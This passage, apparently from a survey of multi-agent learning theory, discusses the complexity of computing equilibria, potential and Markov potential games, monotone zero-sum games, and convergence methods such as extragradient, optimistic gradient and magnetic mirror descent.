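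They also prove a version for approximate equilibria, where each player is within ε of its best payoff. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, it holds for ε up to about 0.09 and covers a set of games with positive volume, so the proof no longer relies on degenerate games. But it again rules out only learning rules whose recurrent points are exactly the approximate equilibria. Most of the games it covers are non-degenerate and so have a rule that converges to an exact equilibrium, which is also an approximate one. A designer who would accept any approximate equilibrium can therefore mostly ignore this result.

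### The cost of a single step

Moving straight towards an equilibrium is easy once someone has found it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore ask whether players can compute each step of a convergent rule in polynomial time, even if the rule takes exponentially many steps.

Their answers depend on the class PPAD. The standard problem in this class involves an enormous network of one-way links, in which each node has at most one link in and one link out. We are given a node where a path starts and a program that lists any node's neighbours, and have to find another end of a path. One must exist, because the path has to stop somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps. Computing a Nash equilibrium is as hard as this problem even with two players, and researchers generally believe no polynomial-time algorithm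 solves either.

When players follow the rule that heads straight for one equilibrium, the direction of a single step defines a line that contains that equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show how to find the equilibria on a given line in polynomial time. The line passes through a limited number of regions, each corresponding to one choice of which actions the players use, and the equilibrium conditions in each region are linear equations. So if players could compute one step quickly in every game, they could also compute an equilibrium quickly, and every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

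The other family of rules cuts the strategy space into slabs. Inside each slab, play moves towards that slab's own equilibrium, and the directions blend so that they agree at the boundaries. If the game has only one equilibrium, the direction of motion always points to it, but if there are several, the blending means that the direction at a random point almost never points exactly to any of them. One could therefore test whether the equilibrium is unique by computing a single step from a random point. Deciding uniqueness is NP-hard, so a fast way to compute the step would give randomised polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP.

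Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same holds in general, meaning that if every game had a convergent rule with quickly computable steps, every problem in PPAD would have a polynomial-time algorithm. They have not proved this, and they explain why the usual approach is unlikely to succeed. That approach would use an algorithm that queries the rule at polynomially many points and computes an equilibrium from the answers. But an adversary can answer every query with a tiny step of a standard learning rule. Although these answers are consistent with some convergent rule, they give the algorithm nothing it could not have computed itself. This argument assumes that PPAD problems are hard.

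For non-degenerate games, then, topology does not prevent learning. Whether complexity does is still open.

### Finding a stationary point when one player minimises and another maximises

Many machine-learning applications need less than a Nash equilibrium, and a stationary point may be enough. This is a weak requirement. For example, the origin is a stationary point of the earlier game −x²/2 + 2xy − 3y²/2, even though x = 0 maximises the x player's cost when y is fixed at 0.

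Let f(x, y) be a smooth function of two lists of d numbers between 0 and 1, with x minimising and y maximising. An ε-approximate stationary point is one where no permitted change by either player promises a first-order gain above ε. An algorithm can query the value and gradient of f at any point. How many queries it needs depends on the shape of f:

| Problem | Queries that suffice or are needed |
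|---|---|
| One minimiser, any smooth cost | About 1/ε² suffice |
| f convex in x and concave in y | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) suffice |
| f concave in y only | Polynomial in d and 1/ε suffice |
| f neither convex in x nor concave in y | Exponentially many in d needed in the worst case |

The last row comes from a May 2026 paper. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of queries needed can be exponential in d even if 1/ε grows only polynomially with d. Here "exponential" means at least 2 to the power of a constant multiple of dᶜ, where c is a fixed positive number that may be less than 1. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture about complexity classes, and the result holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing time between queries. It therefore covers extragradient, optimistic steps,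 adaptive step sizes and any other method that learns about f only by querying it.

In 2021 Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved a similar bound, but only for games in which a joint constraint links the players' choices. In most applications the players choose independently. For example, a generator network's parameters do not restrict those of the discriminator it is trained against.

The older proofs relied heavily on the joint constraint. They start from a known hard problem, finding a point z where a given list of functions F satisfies certain conditions, and set f(x, y) = F(x)·(x − y). If the constraint keeps x and y almost equal, any stationary point of f solves the hard problem. Without the constraint, the payoffs have to keep x and y close. But the players have opposite objectives, so if one gains by moving closer to the other, the other gains by moving away.

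In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni overcame this difficulty in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*. They encode a logical circuit in f, where each node has its own variables for both players. A large distance between the two players' variables represents 1, and a small distance represents 0. The gradients then push each node towards the value its inputs require.

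Each node also exerts an unwanted force on the variables of its inputs. The construction therefore gives every node many copies of its variables and adds a different quadratic term to each copy, so that the term nearly cancels the force in some copies. In a node that should have the value 1, x and y can still stay close, which is a failure, but Bernasconi and Castiglioni arrange the payoffs so that this can happen only at a solution of a second hard problem. Every approximate stationary point therefore solves either the circuit or the second problem, and both are as hard as any problem in PPAD.

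In this proof, the algorithm has a full description of f, so the result is about computing time and assumes that PPAD problems are hard. To prove the unconditional bound, Bernasconi and colleagues add to the circuit a gate whose behaviour an algorithm can discover only by querying it.

Restricting f can make the problem easier. If each player has one parameter, a grid search works, because a stationary point always exists and the gradients change little between neighbouring grid points. For ε = 0.01, the grid needs roughly 10,000 points. With ten parameters per player, it would need at least 10⁴⁰ points, so the difficulty comes from the number of parameters.

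Quadratic functions are easy if the variables have no limits, because the gradients are linear, so a stationary point solves a system of linear equations. They can be hard with limits, because F can be linear in the construction with a joint constraint, which makes f quadratic. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that quadratics are also PPAD-hard with independent limits if the two players must end up with the same strategy. Many learning rules meet this condition when identical players start from the same point in a symmetric game.

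### What a potential function changes

A single minimiser and a pair of players, one minimising and one maximising, both look for a point that a gradient step leaves unchanged. Such a point always exists in both problems, but the single minimiser's problem is much easier to solve. The complexity class CLS formalises this difference. Each problem in CLS has a continuous function g that moves a point and a continuous potential p that scores it. The task is to find a point where applying g no longer lowers p by more than ε. For gradient descent, g is the gradient step and p is the cost.

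In 2021 Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani proved that CLS is the overlap between PPAD and PLS, the class of problems that local search solves by repeatedly improving a score. They also proved that finding the resting points of gradient descent is as hard as any problem in CLS. This is consistent with the bound of about 1/ε² queries, because that bound is polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the number of digits of accuracy. Finding these points is hard only when extreme accuracy is required, whereas the min-max problem is already hard when 1/ε is polynomial in the number of parameters.

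Bernasconi and Castiglioni's theorem shows that gradient descent-ascent is among the hardest problems in PPAD. If this problem were also in CLS, all of PPAD would be too, and the two classes would be equal, which researchers consider unlikely. Unless the classes are equal, no general method turns min-max problems into ones with an efficiently computable potential. Particular games can still have potentials, such as the earlier zero-sum example with potential x² − y².

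The same reasoning gives a partial answer to the conjecture about learning rules. Biggar and colleagues prove that if a convergent rule for all games had quickly computable steps and a quickly computable Lyapunov function, then PPAD would equal CLS, because players could find an equilibrium by local search, using the Lyapunov function as a score. A universal rule with quickly computable steps may still exist, but if PPAD and CLS differ, nobody could track its progress with a quickly computable number that improves at every step, the kind of number that single-agent convergence proofs depend on.

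Approximate equilibria can be easier to find in team games than in the PPAD-hard cases. Anagnostides and colleagues show that when two players with a common payoff face one adversary, finding one is exactly as hard as the hardest problems in CLS. With three players on each side, the problem is PPAD-hard if the equilibrium must be symmetric.

### Markov games

For a single agent, dynamic programming finds a near-optimal stationary policy in polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that finding a stationary equilibrium of a discounted general-sum Markov game is PPAD-hard, even when there are only two players, they take turns, and the discount factor and accuracy are fixed.

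It also covers coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker target than Nash equilibrium. In a game with a single move, each player receives a suggested action from a shared random signal, and no player can gain by committing to something else before seeing the signal. Such equilibria are usually easy to compute in these games because the players can coordinate. In a turn-based game, however, only one player acts in each state, so a signal that depends only on the state cannot coordinate different players' actions. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium, and just as hard to find.

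The difficulty disappears if policies may depend on time as well as on the state. Daskalakis and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning coarse correlated equilibria with such policies, in which the players share a source of randomness. Cyclic equilibria, which value iteration can find in some games, also use policies that depend on more than the state. Independent policy-gradient learners usually use policies that depend only on the state, because each learner stores and improves a single policy.

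### Worst cases and typical games

A hardness theorem means that every fast algorithm fails on some games, but those games may be nothing like the ones people play or train on. The construction of Bernasconi and Castiglioni gives every node of the circuit at least 2⁶⁴ copies of its variables, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and requires an accuracy finer than 10⁻⁴². Smaller constants might work, but the proof gives no reason to expect that the loss function of an image generator contains such a circuit. A hardness result for finding equilibria also doesn't imply that a learner will cycle. The learner may instead settle slowly, or reach a useful strategy that is not an equilibrium.

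The uncoupled-dynamics theorem is closer to practice, because its three-player game is small and the obstacle persists when the payoffs change slightly. But it concerns mixed equilibria, in which players have to randomise. If a game has an equilibrium in which each player makes a fixed choice and strictly prefers it to the alternatives, small displacements do not change anyone's best action, and ordinary gradient play returns to the equilibrium from nearby. How often the theorem matters therefore depends on how many games have only mixed equilibria, and on how often learners that start far from an equilibrium find one. All of these theorems are compatible with gradient play succeeding in 99% of the games that anyone cares about.

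## Convergence proofs for games with a shared potential function

The hardness theorems concern methods that have to work in every game. A method that only has to work in games with a particular structure can do much better. An exact potential, which the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined in 1996, comes closest to restoring the single-agent guarantees. It is one function Φ of everyone's strategies that records each player's gain from changing its own strategy:

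u_i(new, others) − u_i(old, others) = Φ(new, others) − Φ(old, others)

Here u_i is player i's payoff, and the equation must hold for every player, every pair of that player's strategies, and every combination of the other players' strategies. Φ need not equal any player's payoff or the sum of all payoffs.

### Testing for a potential

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with unequal payoffs:

| | Column: A | Column: B |
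|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Row: B | 5, 4 | 1, 0 |

We can test for a potential by moving around the four cells and adding up the gains of whichever player switches. From (A, A), the row player gains 3 by switching to B, the column player loses 4 by switching to B, the row player gains 3 by switching back, and the column player loses 2 by switching back. The sum is zero, so we can choose Φ so that each gain or loss equals the change in Φ. Its values are 0 at (A, A), 2 at (A, B), 3 at (B, A) and −1 at (B, B). In matching pennies, the player who wants to switch gains 2 at each of the four moves, so the sum is 8. That game has no potential, because Φ would have to increase at every move and still return to its starting value. A larger finite game has a potential if every such loop, in which two players switch and then switch back, sums to zero.

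If players move one at a time and switch only when they gain, every switch raises Φ, so no combination of choices can repeat. A finite game has finitely many combinations, so the switching must stop, and it stops at a pure-strategy equilibrium.

For smooth games, the test uses second derivatives. If x and y are the two players' parameters, each player's gradient must match the gradient of Φ in that player's own parameter. The order of differentiation does not matter for Φ, so

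∂²u₁/∂x∂y = ∂²u₂/∂x∂y

at every point. This condition makes the game Jacobian symmetric. If it holds throughout a region without holes, a potential exists, and gradient play climbs it as a single learner would.

### Two competing firms

Players can have a potential even if they are rivals. Suppose two firms sell the same product in quantities q₁ and q₂, at a price of a − (q₁ + q₂), and each unit costs c to make. With a − c = 12, firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), so every unit its rival sells costs it money. The cross-derivative of each firm's profit is −1, and the game has the potential

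Φ = 12(q₁ + q₂) − (q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂)

The game Jacobian is [[2, 1], [1, 2]], with eigenvalues 3 and 1. Gradient play therefore converges for any step size below 2/3. Φ has a single peak, so the firms reach q₁ = q₂ = 4 from any starting point.

The firms' profits need not rise as they converge. If both firms start at 3 and use a step size of 0.1, both move to 3.3, which lowers each firm's profit from 18 to 17.82 and raises Φ from 45 to 46.53. Every later step lowers both profits further, toward 16. Neither firm could use its own profit to measure progress, but −Φ is a Lyapunov function for the pair.

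Matching pennies also has opposed interests, but its cross-derivatives are 4 and −4. If the mismatcher moves towards Heads, the matcher wants to follow, but the mismatcher wants to move away from Heads if the matcher moves towards it. In the quantity game, more output by either firm makes the other want to produce less. Rivalry alone therefore does not make gradient play fail. If a game's cross-derivatives were −1 and −2, halving the second player's payoff would make them equal, and gradient play would still climb a potential, with unequal step sizes. This does not work for matching pennies, because positive scaling cannot change the sign of a cross-derivative.

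Gradient play still converges only if its steps are small enough. With four such firms, the equilibrium quantity is 2.4 each and the step size must be below 2/5. A best response in this game is the same as a gradient step of size ½, which is small enough for two firms but too large for four. If all four start at 2 and repeatedly switch to their best responses at the same time, they each produce 3, then 1.5, 3.75 and 0.375, and eventually alternate between 0 and 6. If they take turns instead, every best response raises Φ and their quantities converge.

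### Convergence to a poor equilibrium

A potential guarantees convergence but does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Garrido-Merchán's game has equilibria at (A, B), where Φ is 2, and (B, A), where Φ is 3, and the starting point determines which of these the players reach. It also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise, but gradient play almost never converges to it because it is a saddle point of Φ.

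Players can reach the optimum of a potential function and still get a bad outcome. Suppose drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours when a fraction x of them use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the average journey is an hour. An even split would average 45 minutes. Garrido-Merchán notes that 4/3, the ratio of these two averages, is the worst possible whenever travel times rise linearly with traffic. The drivers' potential, written as a cost, is 1 − x + x²/2, which is lowest at x = 1. Because the drivers have already minimised it, a better learning algorithm would not produce the even split, but a toll worth x hours on the second road would.

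### Markov potential games

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to games with states. Let V_i(s, π) be player i's expected discounted reward from state s when the players follow the policies π. A Markov potential game has a function Φ(s, π) that, for every state s and every player i, changes by the same amount as V_i(s, π) when only player i changes its policy.

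The rewards in each state of a game can have a potential without the game being a Markov potential game. In one published example, player A receives 2 in every round spent in state 0, and player B receives 2 in every round spent in state 1. Actions do not affect the immediate rewards, so each state on its own trivially has a potential. However, the game stays in its current state if the players' actions match and changes state if they differ. In state 0, A therefore wants to match and B wants to mismatch, as in matching pennies. No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium, so this is not a Markov potential game, since every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium.

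A game can also have a potential function when one of its states does not. In another example, the players compete for a fixed sum in the first state, which has no potential, and then pass through a second state where each receives what the other has just won, adjusted for discounting. Their interests over the two states are identical, so the whole game has a potential.

A Markov game has a shared potential function if the game at each state has a potential and the players' actions do not affect the transitions, or if all players receive the same reward. Many practical problems meet neither condition, and *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) identifies the lack of provable real-world examples as a main challenge for this theory.

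If a game does have a Markov potential Φ, independent policy gradient works. Each player needs only the gradient of its own value with respect to its own policy, which equals the corresponding block of Φ's gradient. Each player can also keep its own probabilities valid separately, so the players' updates together make one step of gradient ascent on Φ. With small enough steps, the players eventually reach a point where Φ is nearly stationary. As in LQ games, small gradients mean that each player is close to a best response, so this point is an approximate equilibrium.

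Leonardos and colleagues prove that the players reach a point where none can gain more than ε within

16nγD²SAΦ_max / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²)

steps. Here n is the number of players, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any player has, and Φ_max a bound on the potential. D measures how much more often a policy can visit a state than play starts there. The bound grows only linearly with n, although the number of joint actions grows exponentially. But the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is 100,000 when γ = 0.9 and 10 billion when γ = 0.99. The theorem also promises only that some policy during the run is good, not necessarily the last one.

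If players estimate their gradients from sampled play, the bound rises to order 1/ε⁶, so a tenfold gain in accuracy may take a million times as many steps. Etesami's review of later work reports that, with exact policy evaluation, natural policy gradient needs only about 1/ε steps under an extra condition on the gap between the best actions and the rest. The review also cites a proof that the method's last iterate converges, though without a rate.

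Different equilibria of a Markov potential game can have different values, and the players may stop at any of them, so only part of the single-agent guarantee holds.

### Potentials that are slightly wrong

Guo and colleagues relax the definition to that of a Markov α-potential game, in which the change in Φ may differ from the change in the deviating player's value by up to α. If the players' policies together maximise Φ from every state, no player can raise Φ by deviating alone. No player can therefore gain more than α by deviating, so the policies form an α-approximate equilibrium.

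Every Markov game with finitely many states and actions fits this definition for some α. Even Φ = 0 works, with α equal to the most any player could ever gain. The label is therefore informative only if α is small compared with the payoffs. For a team whose members' rewards each differ from a common reward by at most κ, Guo and colleagues prove that

α ≤ 2κ/(1 − γ)²

With rewards between 0 and 1, κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 2, and a player's total discounted reward is at most 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 200, which is useless because the total cannot exceed 100. The true α may be much smaller than the bound. Guo and colleagues also compute bounds numerically by optimising over possible potentials, and in a three-player example these bounds grew far more slowly with γ.

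They also study Markov congestion games, in which players choose resources, such as roads, whose rewards depend on how many others use them and on a changing state. Their bound on α is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of players. But their model also divides each player's payoff by N, so the bound does not shrink relative to the size of the payoffs.

Learning can magnify the error. Guo and colleagues analyse a variant of policy gradient in which all players update at once using exact values. They measure the largest gain available to any player at each update and average it over T updates. This average is at most a factor depending on the game times

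√(C/T + N²α)

where C bounds how much Φ can vary. With α = 0, the average gap falls to zero as T grows. Otherwise the bound levels off at a multiple of N√α, so cutting α a hundredfold improves the final guarantee only tenfold. The definition limits the size of the error in Φ but not its slope. A small gradient step may change a player's value by less than α, and Φ can then fall even though the player has moved in the right direction.

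### Continuous control and congestion

Two 2026 papers obtain a better dependence on the error by using more of the game's structure. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Plank and Zhang, 2026) studies continuous-time, finite-horizon LQ games. Each player controls its own randomly disturbed state with a policy that depends only on that state. The players interact through their costs. For example, player i's cost may include the term ω_ij(X_i − X_j)², which penalises distance from player j, where X_i and X_j are their states and ω_ij is the weight that i places on j.

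If every pair of players has ω_ij = ω_ji, the game has an exact potential. Plank and Zhang prove that independent policy gradient then converges to an equilibrium from any reasonable start, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor per update. The total computation grows in proportion to N log(1/ε). If the weights differ, they measure the asymmetry by

C_Q = max over i of Σ_j |ω_ij − ω_ji|

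and add a cap on part of each policy, since α also grows with how far the states can move. The players then converge just as fast to an approximate equilibrium, whose error is proportional to C_Q instead of its square root. With two players and weights of 1 and 0.8, C_Q is 0.2, and equalising the weights removes the error.

These theorems are consistent with the limit cycles that Mazumdar and colleagues found in LQ games. In those games, the controllers all steered one shared state and reacted to all of it, so each could influence how the others would act later. Plank and Zhang's players cannot react to one another's states.

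Etesami (2026) studies learning when each player sees the state and its own realised costs, but not the other players' actions or policies. The average gap to equilibrium falls like T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, if players hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, and like T^(−2/15) if they update after every cost. Halving the part of the gap that depends on T takes 16 times as much data in the first case and about 180 times as much in the second. Both bounds also contain terms that more data cannot remove, which come from α, bias in the players' estimates, and how strongly one player's action affects the next state.

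The analysis generally amplifies α, but if Φ is itself the expected discounted total of one shared reward function, α enters the bound only once, as an added term. Etesami applies the theory to congestion games in which each resource's state evolves independently, including a problem where players send jobs to machines.

### Measuring how near a game is to a potential game

To use these results, an engineer has to show that their game is close to a potential game. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) show how to measure this for finite games. They connect every two cells of the payoff table that differ in one player's choice, and label the connection with that player's gain from switching. These gains split uniquely into a potential part, in which each gain is the difference in height between two cells, and a harmonic part, in which the net gain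 from all switches into a cell is zero. Matching pennies is purely harmonic, and in *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) prove that a standard learning rule keeps returning close to its starting point in such games.

We can split a two-by-two game into its potential and harmonic parts by hand. If we change the column player's payoff at (B, B) in Garrido-Merchán's game from 0 to 2, the gains round the loop become 3, −2, 3 and −2, which sum to 2. The harmonic part is a quarter of that sum, or 0.5 per switch, which leaves a potential part of 2.5, −2.5, 2.5 and −2.5. Any equilibrium of the potential part is an approximate equilibrium of the full game, in which no player can gain more than 0.5 by switching.

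The labels leave out what Candogan and colleagues call the non-strategic part, which is the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the other players do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player averages 4 over its two choices if the other cooperates and 0.5 if the other defects. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.5 each for mutual defection and −1 each for mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is still the equilibrium, but it now also has the highest total payoff. The non-strategic part therefore changes how good an equilibrium is but not which outcomes are equilibria, and learners who follow their own gains ignore it.

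Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turn the split into a score. They divide the size of the potential part by the sum of the sizes of the potential and harmonic parts, where size is the square root of the summed squares. The altered two-by-two game scores 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83. Doubling all payoffs would double α but leave this score unchanged. Among standard games they report:

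| Game | Potentialness |
|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 |
| Shapley's game | 0.36 |
| Battle of the sexes (two people want to meet but prefer different places) | 0.94 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 |

A learning rule that shifts probability towards better-paying choices converged only in the last two games. Among auctions with known values, it did not converge in the all-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids. That auction had the lowest score of the economic games tested and has no equilibrium in fixed bids. The rule converged in first-price and second-price auctions, which scored higher.

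The score alone is not enough to predict whether learning will converge. When Bichler and colleagues mixed the potential and harmonic parts of each auction in different proportions, learning began to converge above a certain score, but that threshold varied from game to game. In each game, it was the score at which an equilibrium appeared where every player makes a fixed choice and would do worse by changing it alone. The calculation also grows rapidly as players are added. With five choices each, it needs a matrix with about 10,000 entries for two players and 10 million for four. It does not yet cover games with continuous strategies.

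## Convergence proofs for zero-sum and monotone games

Matching pennies has no potential function, so a convergence proof needs another measure of progress. Because the players' interests are opposed, a natural measure is their distance from the equilibrium. Gradient play in continuous time never increases this distance in a large class of games known as monotone games. In matching pennies the distance stays constant, so the players circle the equilibrium. Most convergence proofs for zero-sum games therefore use a different learning rule or a different definition of the rule's output.

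### Monotone games

Let z be the list of all the players' strategies, and let ξ(z) be their stacked gradients, with each objective written as a cost. A game is monotone if

(ξ(z) − ξ(z′)) · (z − z′) ≥ 0

for every pair of points z and z′. With a single learner, this holds exactly when the cost is convex. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, list quantity competition between firms, some auctions and some congestion games as further examples.

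An equivalent test is that the symmetric part S of the game Jacobian has no negative eigenvalue anywhere. Suppose x minimises f(x, y) and y maximises it. With subscripts for second derivatives, the Jacobian is

J = [[f_xx, f_xy], [−f_yx, −f_yy]]

The off-diagonal blocks cancel in S, leaving f_xx and −f_yy. If f is convex in x and concave in y, neither block has a negative eigenvalue. Every convex-concave zero-sum game is therefore monotone, however strongly the players affect each other. In games that are not zero-sum, the off-diagonal blocks need not cancel, and in the one-variable LQ game they produced the negative eigenvalue that made the controllers diverge.

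In a monotone game each player's cost is convex in its own strategy, so a stationary point is a best response for everyone. Players cannot settle at a maximum of their own cost, as x did in the game −x²/2 + 2xy − 3y²/2. Nor can an equilibrium z* repel them in continuous time. No player gains by moving away from z*, so ξ(z*)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every permitted z. Adding the monotonicity condition gives

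ξ(z) · (z − z*) ≥ 0

Gradient play moves in the direction −ξ(z), so it never heads away from z*.

A game is strongly monotone if the left side of the first inequality is at least μ‖z − z′‖² for some positive μ. If ξ also changes by at most L times the distance moved, a gradient step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by at most

1 − 2ημ + η²L²

This is below 1 whenever η is below 2μ/L², so plain gradient play converges geometrically. At the best step size the factor is 1 − μ²/L². The earlier game with eigenvalues 0.01 ± i has μ = 0.01 and L of about 1, so the factor is 0.9999. This is why halving the distance took about 14,000 steps.

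In the game xy, ξ = (y, −x), and the left side of the monotonicity condition is always zero. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, call such games null-monotone. All two-player zero-sum games with finitely many choices are null-monotone, because each player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities. These games are monotone, but they have no damping, and plain gradient play spirals outwards.

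### Averaging the strategies

Averaging changes the output of the learning rule but not the rule itself. The gap of a pair of strategies is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero only at an equilibrium.

Suppose two players have finished T rounds of a zero-sum matrix game with regrets R₁ and R₂, and the first player has earned v per round on average. The first player's best fixed strategy would have earned v + R₁/T. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so this is also the most the first player could earn against the opponent's average strategy. By the same argument, the second player could hold the first player's average strategy down to v − R₂/T. The gap of the two average strategies is the difference:

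(v + R₁/T) − (v − R₂/T) = (R₁ + R₂)/T

The payoff v cancels because one player's gain is the other's loss. With standard low-regret methods, each player's regret grows like √T, so the gap of the average strategies shrinks like 1/√T. If each player's regret is 100 pennies after 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, the gap is 0.02 pennies a round, even if the current strategies are still cycling.

Fictitious play does not guarantee low regret, so its convergence needs a separate proof. In 1951 Julia Robinson proved that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. If the players have m and n choices, her proof gives a bound on the gap to equilibrium that shrinks like t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds. With ten choices each, halving the gap could therefore take 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate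 is t^(−1/2), at which halving the gap would take four times as many rounds.

Karlin's conjecture is false. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten choices per player where the rate is no better than t^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first round. For every whole number k ≥ 2, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 choices per player and rate t^(−1/k). With 76 choices the rate is t^(−1/8), so halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. They checked the proof with Lean, a proof assistant.

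Their construction starts from rock-paper-scissors, where lap number q through the three choices takes about 9q rounds and raises the best choice's total payoff by 1. After q laps, the players have played about 4.5q² rounds, and either could have gained at most about q in total. The gap per round therefore falls like 1/q, or t^(−1/2) after t rounds. In the larger games, extra choices make the lap length grow as a higher power of q. The latest lap's share of the history shrinks to zero in all these zero-sum games, whereas in Shapley's general-sum game each lap takes almost ten times as long as the one before, so the latest lap always makes up most of the average.

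Averages are less useful when the strategies are neural networks. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average such policies, since averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour. Zhang and Stella (2026) note in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* that if the game changes over time, an average also gives weight to outdated strategies. Both problems are reasons to want the last iterate to converge.

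### Looking ahead

The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, and then uses them to move from the original point. In the game xy, the trial point is

x′ = x − ηy, y′ = y + ηx

and the actual step is

new x = x − ηy′ = (1 − η²)x − ηy

new y = y + ηx′ = (1 − η²)y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²)

From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the trial point is (1, 0.1) and the players move to (0.99, 0.1). A plain step follows the tangent to the circle and ends outside it. The players instead use the gradient at the trial point, which is slightly farther round the circle, so their step points slightly inwards. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 0.9901, and after 100 steps the distance has fallen from 1 to about 0.61. Plain gradient play would have increased it to 1.64.

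Each extragradient step needs two gradients. The optimistic gradient method needs only one, because it uses the gradient from the previous step to look ahead:

z(t+1) = z(t) − 2ηξ(z(t)) + ηξ(z(t−1))

The gradient changes little between small steps, so the stored gradient is a good substitute. For the objective xy, with η = 0.1 and an ordinary gradient step first, this method also reduces the distance to about 0.61 in 100 steps. G. M. Korpelevich introduced the two-gradient version in 1976, and L. D. Popov introduced the one-gradient version in 1980.

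In zero-sum matrix games with exact payoffs, the last iterate of optimistic mirror descent, a version of this method for probabilities, converges geometrically at a speed that depends on the game. Fiegel and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that any last-iterate bound of order 1/T for optimistic mirror descent must also depend on the game, although other methods achieve a 1/T bound without this dependence.

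With noisy gradients, the look-ahead step no longer brings the players all the way to the equilibrium. Suppose each gradient measured in xy has independent random errors of variance σ² in both coordinates. An extragradient step removes a fraction of about η² from the squared distance, but the errors add about 2η²σ² on average. These effects balance when the squared distance is near 2σ². Both scale with η², so a smaller step does not bring the players closer. Plain gradient play does worse. Lotidis and colleagues prove that in a continuous-time version of xy with noise, the average squared distance grows without limit, and the expected time to get closer to the equilibrium than at the start is infinite. In the strongly monotone game x²/2 − y²/2, the same noise keeps the players near the equilibrium, at an average squared distance of σ².

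These results assume that errors are random and average out to zero, but deliberate errors can keep players from the equilibrium even in strongly monotone games. In *Single-agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker can lead all the players to a different point by altering the payoffs that one of them observes. The total alteration needed grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For the two algorithms they analysed in detail, faster convergence came with greater vulnerability to the attack.

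### A pull towards a reference strategy

Regularisation adds the missing damping. In xy, adding τ/2 times each player's squared distance from a fixed reference value to that player's loss changes the Jacobian to [[τ, 1], [−1, τ]], so the game is strongly monotone with μ = τ. With τ = η = 0.1, a plain gradient step multiplies the squared distance from the new equilibrium by 0.9901, the same factor as extragradient. But regularisation also moves the equilibrium. If the reference point is (1, 0), the equilibrium moves from (0, 0) to about (0.01, 0.10).

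Magnetic mirror descent, a method due to Samuel Sokota and colleagues, applies this idea to policies. If π(a) is the current probability of action a, q(a) its expected payoff against the opponent's current policy, and ρ the reference policy, the update is

new π(a) ∝ [π(a) · ρ(a)^(ητ) · exp(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+ητ))

The symbol ∝ means that the player rescales the results to sum to 1. When τ = 0, this is the exponential weights method, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηq(a)). A positive τ pulls the policy towards ρ, and the policies stop changing when π(a) ∝ ρ(a)exp(q(a)/τ) for both players. If ρ gives every action the same probability, these final policies form a quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but no action has probability zero.

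The shift can be small. Suppose the matcher wins 3 pennies when both coins show Heads and 1 when both show Tails, and loses 1 when they differ. At the Nash equilibrium, both players show Heads a third of the time. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the matcher shows Heads 34.6% of the time and the mismatcher 32.3%. The gap is 0.046 pennies a round.

The players can remove this error by reducing τ over time or by periodically replacing the reference with their current policies. In xy with τ = 0.1, each replacement brings the reference about ten times closer to the origin. Regularised Nash dynamics, which researchers have also run with neural networks, uses the second approach. Zhang and Stella object that both approaches need careful tuning, which becomes harder when the payoffs are unknown or changing. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with drifting payoffs, they found that regularised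 learning oscillated widely. An unregularised rule from evolutionary game theory, which shifts probability towards actions that beat the player's current average payoff, stayed closer to the equilibrium.

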